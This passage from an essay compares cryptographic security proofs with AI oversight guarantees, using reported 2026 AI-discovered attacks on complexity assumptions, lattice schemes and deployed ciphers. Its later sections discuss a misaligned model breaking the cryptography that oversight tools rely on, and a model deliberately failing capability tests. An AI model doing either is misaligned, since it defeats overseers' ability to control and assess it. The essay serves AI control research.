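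The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that one of its models had found a disproof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Anthropic posted another at about the same time and that a simpler one followed in November. Any lower bound that assumed the hypothesis is now unsupported.

In practice, though, nothing has changed, because the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the constants in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The better of the two versions does so only for puzzles with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

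The nonprofit Resolution hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees about training, but these could be empty in the same way if they required more data than exists.

Unlike the other differences, this one can be fixed simply by stating the constants. Bellare and colleagues did so for encryption in the 1990s. In AI oversight, researchers can already calculate a depth bound for a particular Gemma model, or the error rate that 3,000 tests can support. Some figures may be discouraging, such as the 20 million human judgements that one debate protocol requires in theory, but they at least help researchers see which part of the method needs work.

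### New algorithms against old assumptions

Cryptography's limits on attackers are less firm than the comparison suggests. Except in a few cases, such as the one-time pad, they depend on the belief that no algorithm can break the scheme within the time allowed. Limiting an attacker's computing time does not limit the ingenuity they can use to find such an algorithm, and in late 2026 AI systems began to supply this kind of ingenuity.

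A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the corners on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on problems such as recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Large quantum computers could break much of the older public-key cryptography, and the US standards agency NIST has chosen lattice systems to replace it. Its standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes keys shorter.

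On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group that includes cryptographers Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, gives its running time, apart from smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected.

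Whether the attack is practical depends on the constants. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, n is 256. If the exponent were log₂ n, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps. A conventional supercomputer of the kind Katz and Lindell described could perform that many ordinary operations in about 15 minutes. The real exponent is much larger. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard. Older attacks need far less computation than the new one and are already infeasible. The standards also gain security by increasing k while n stays at 256, so an attack that improves as n grows doesn't directly apply.

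Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers on the main lattice systems, and none for quantum computers on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hasty mistake is the greater risk.

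The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more worried. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written just before the paper came out, he concluded that the structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and warned that constants often improve. After seeing the paper, he added that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of k, and that the effect on real encryption may depend on whether someone can improve that part. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this along with a Reuters report that Anthropic has lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards.

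One broken assumption can endanger others. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT combine work on the exponential time hypothesis with structured lattices. If the theorem it borrows is right, the resulting attack runs on ordinary computers and takes less than exponential time in some cases. The attack isn't practical, because the borrowed method only helps on astronomically large problems.

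The discoveries about cryptography already in use are probably more serious, but much less about them is public. Three US government bodies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some current systems but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

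Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected, but they did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, which help to secure most web connections, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Nobody has confirmed this.

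The companies also state that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Someone who vouched for one of these systems could have been right about the attacker's computing power but wrong about the attacker's chance of success.

This matters for AI oversight because some of the defences depend on cryptography. AgentCrypt encrypts what agents send, and Liu and Sharma's training records rely on a dishonest trainer being unable to forge signatures. A company that uses such tools against a misaligned model assumes the model can't break them, but models have recently found weaknesses in cryptography that people trusted. Where possible, the company should choose protections that don't rely on a hardness assumption, such as audits chosen with physical randomness. It also needs to be able to quickly replace any cryptographic algorithm it still depends on.

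### Whether attacks make cryptography stronger

Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) argues that people should welcome such discoveries, because confidence in a system comes from its ability to withstand scrutiny and to change when someone finds a flaw. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

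Events so far mostly support her. The companies that found the weaknesses reported them to the government, and replacement standards based on different mathematics already existed. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different foundations, so that one discovery can't break both. Ben-Sasson gives similar advice in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026), though he also promotes the hash-based methods his company uses.

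Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, and replacing a broken standard can't protect what they have collected. Scrutiny helps most when other people can see the results. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government won't identify the affected algorithms. He also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. He thinks this is unwise and won't succeed.

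CIRG asks AI labs to publish their failures too, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt. Katz and Lindell preferred old assumptions because many people had tried to refute them. Only the labs know whether an assumption that has survived 40 years of human effort has also survived a month of serious effort by AI.

AI developers can use the same cycle of attack and repair on their monitors, as long as they can still make repairs after a failure. They can after a red-team exercise, but they might not be able to after a real theft of a model's weights.

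### Fatal differences and repairable ones

Two of these differences can make the comparison fail completely. If nobody can define what counts as harm, we can't define a game for the adversary to win or bound the probability that it wins. And if the only evidence for a limit on a system's skill is a test that the system could have failed on purpose, the limit may not exist. Each problem affects only some claims. A company can define the theft of its weights exactly, and it can enforce a limit on queries without relying on the model's cooperation. The claim that a model will give good advice on safety research has both problems.

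The lack of a reduction is a less serious problem. A monitoring claim without one rests, like the security of AES, on a record of failed attacks instead of a proof, although its record will be shorter. Calculating the constants in an asymptotic result would show whether it is useful in practice.

The comparison is also weaker because training produces the adversary. A worst-case bound still holds, but it may be far too pessimistic, and it doesn't account for the developers' chance to train a model that doesn't attack.

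New algorithms weaken guarantees in both cryptography and AI. A claim that assumes a model can't forge a signature needs a date and the name of the signature scheme, so that people know which claims to withdraw when the scheme is broken.
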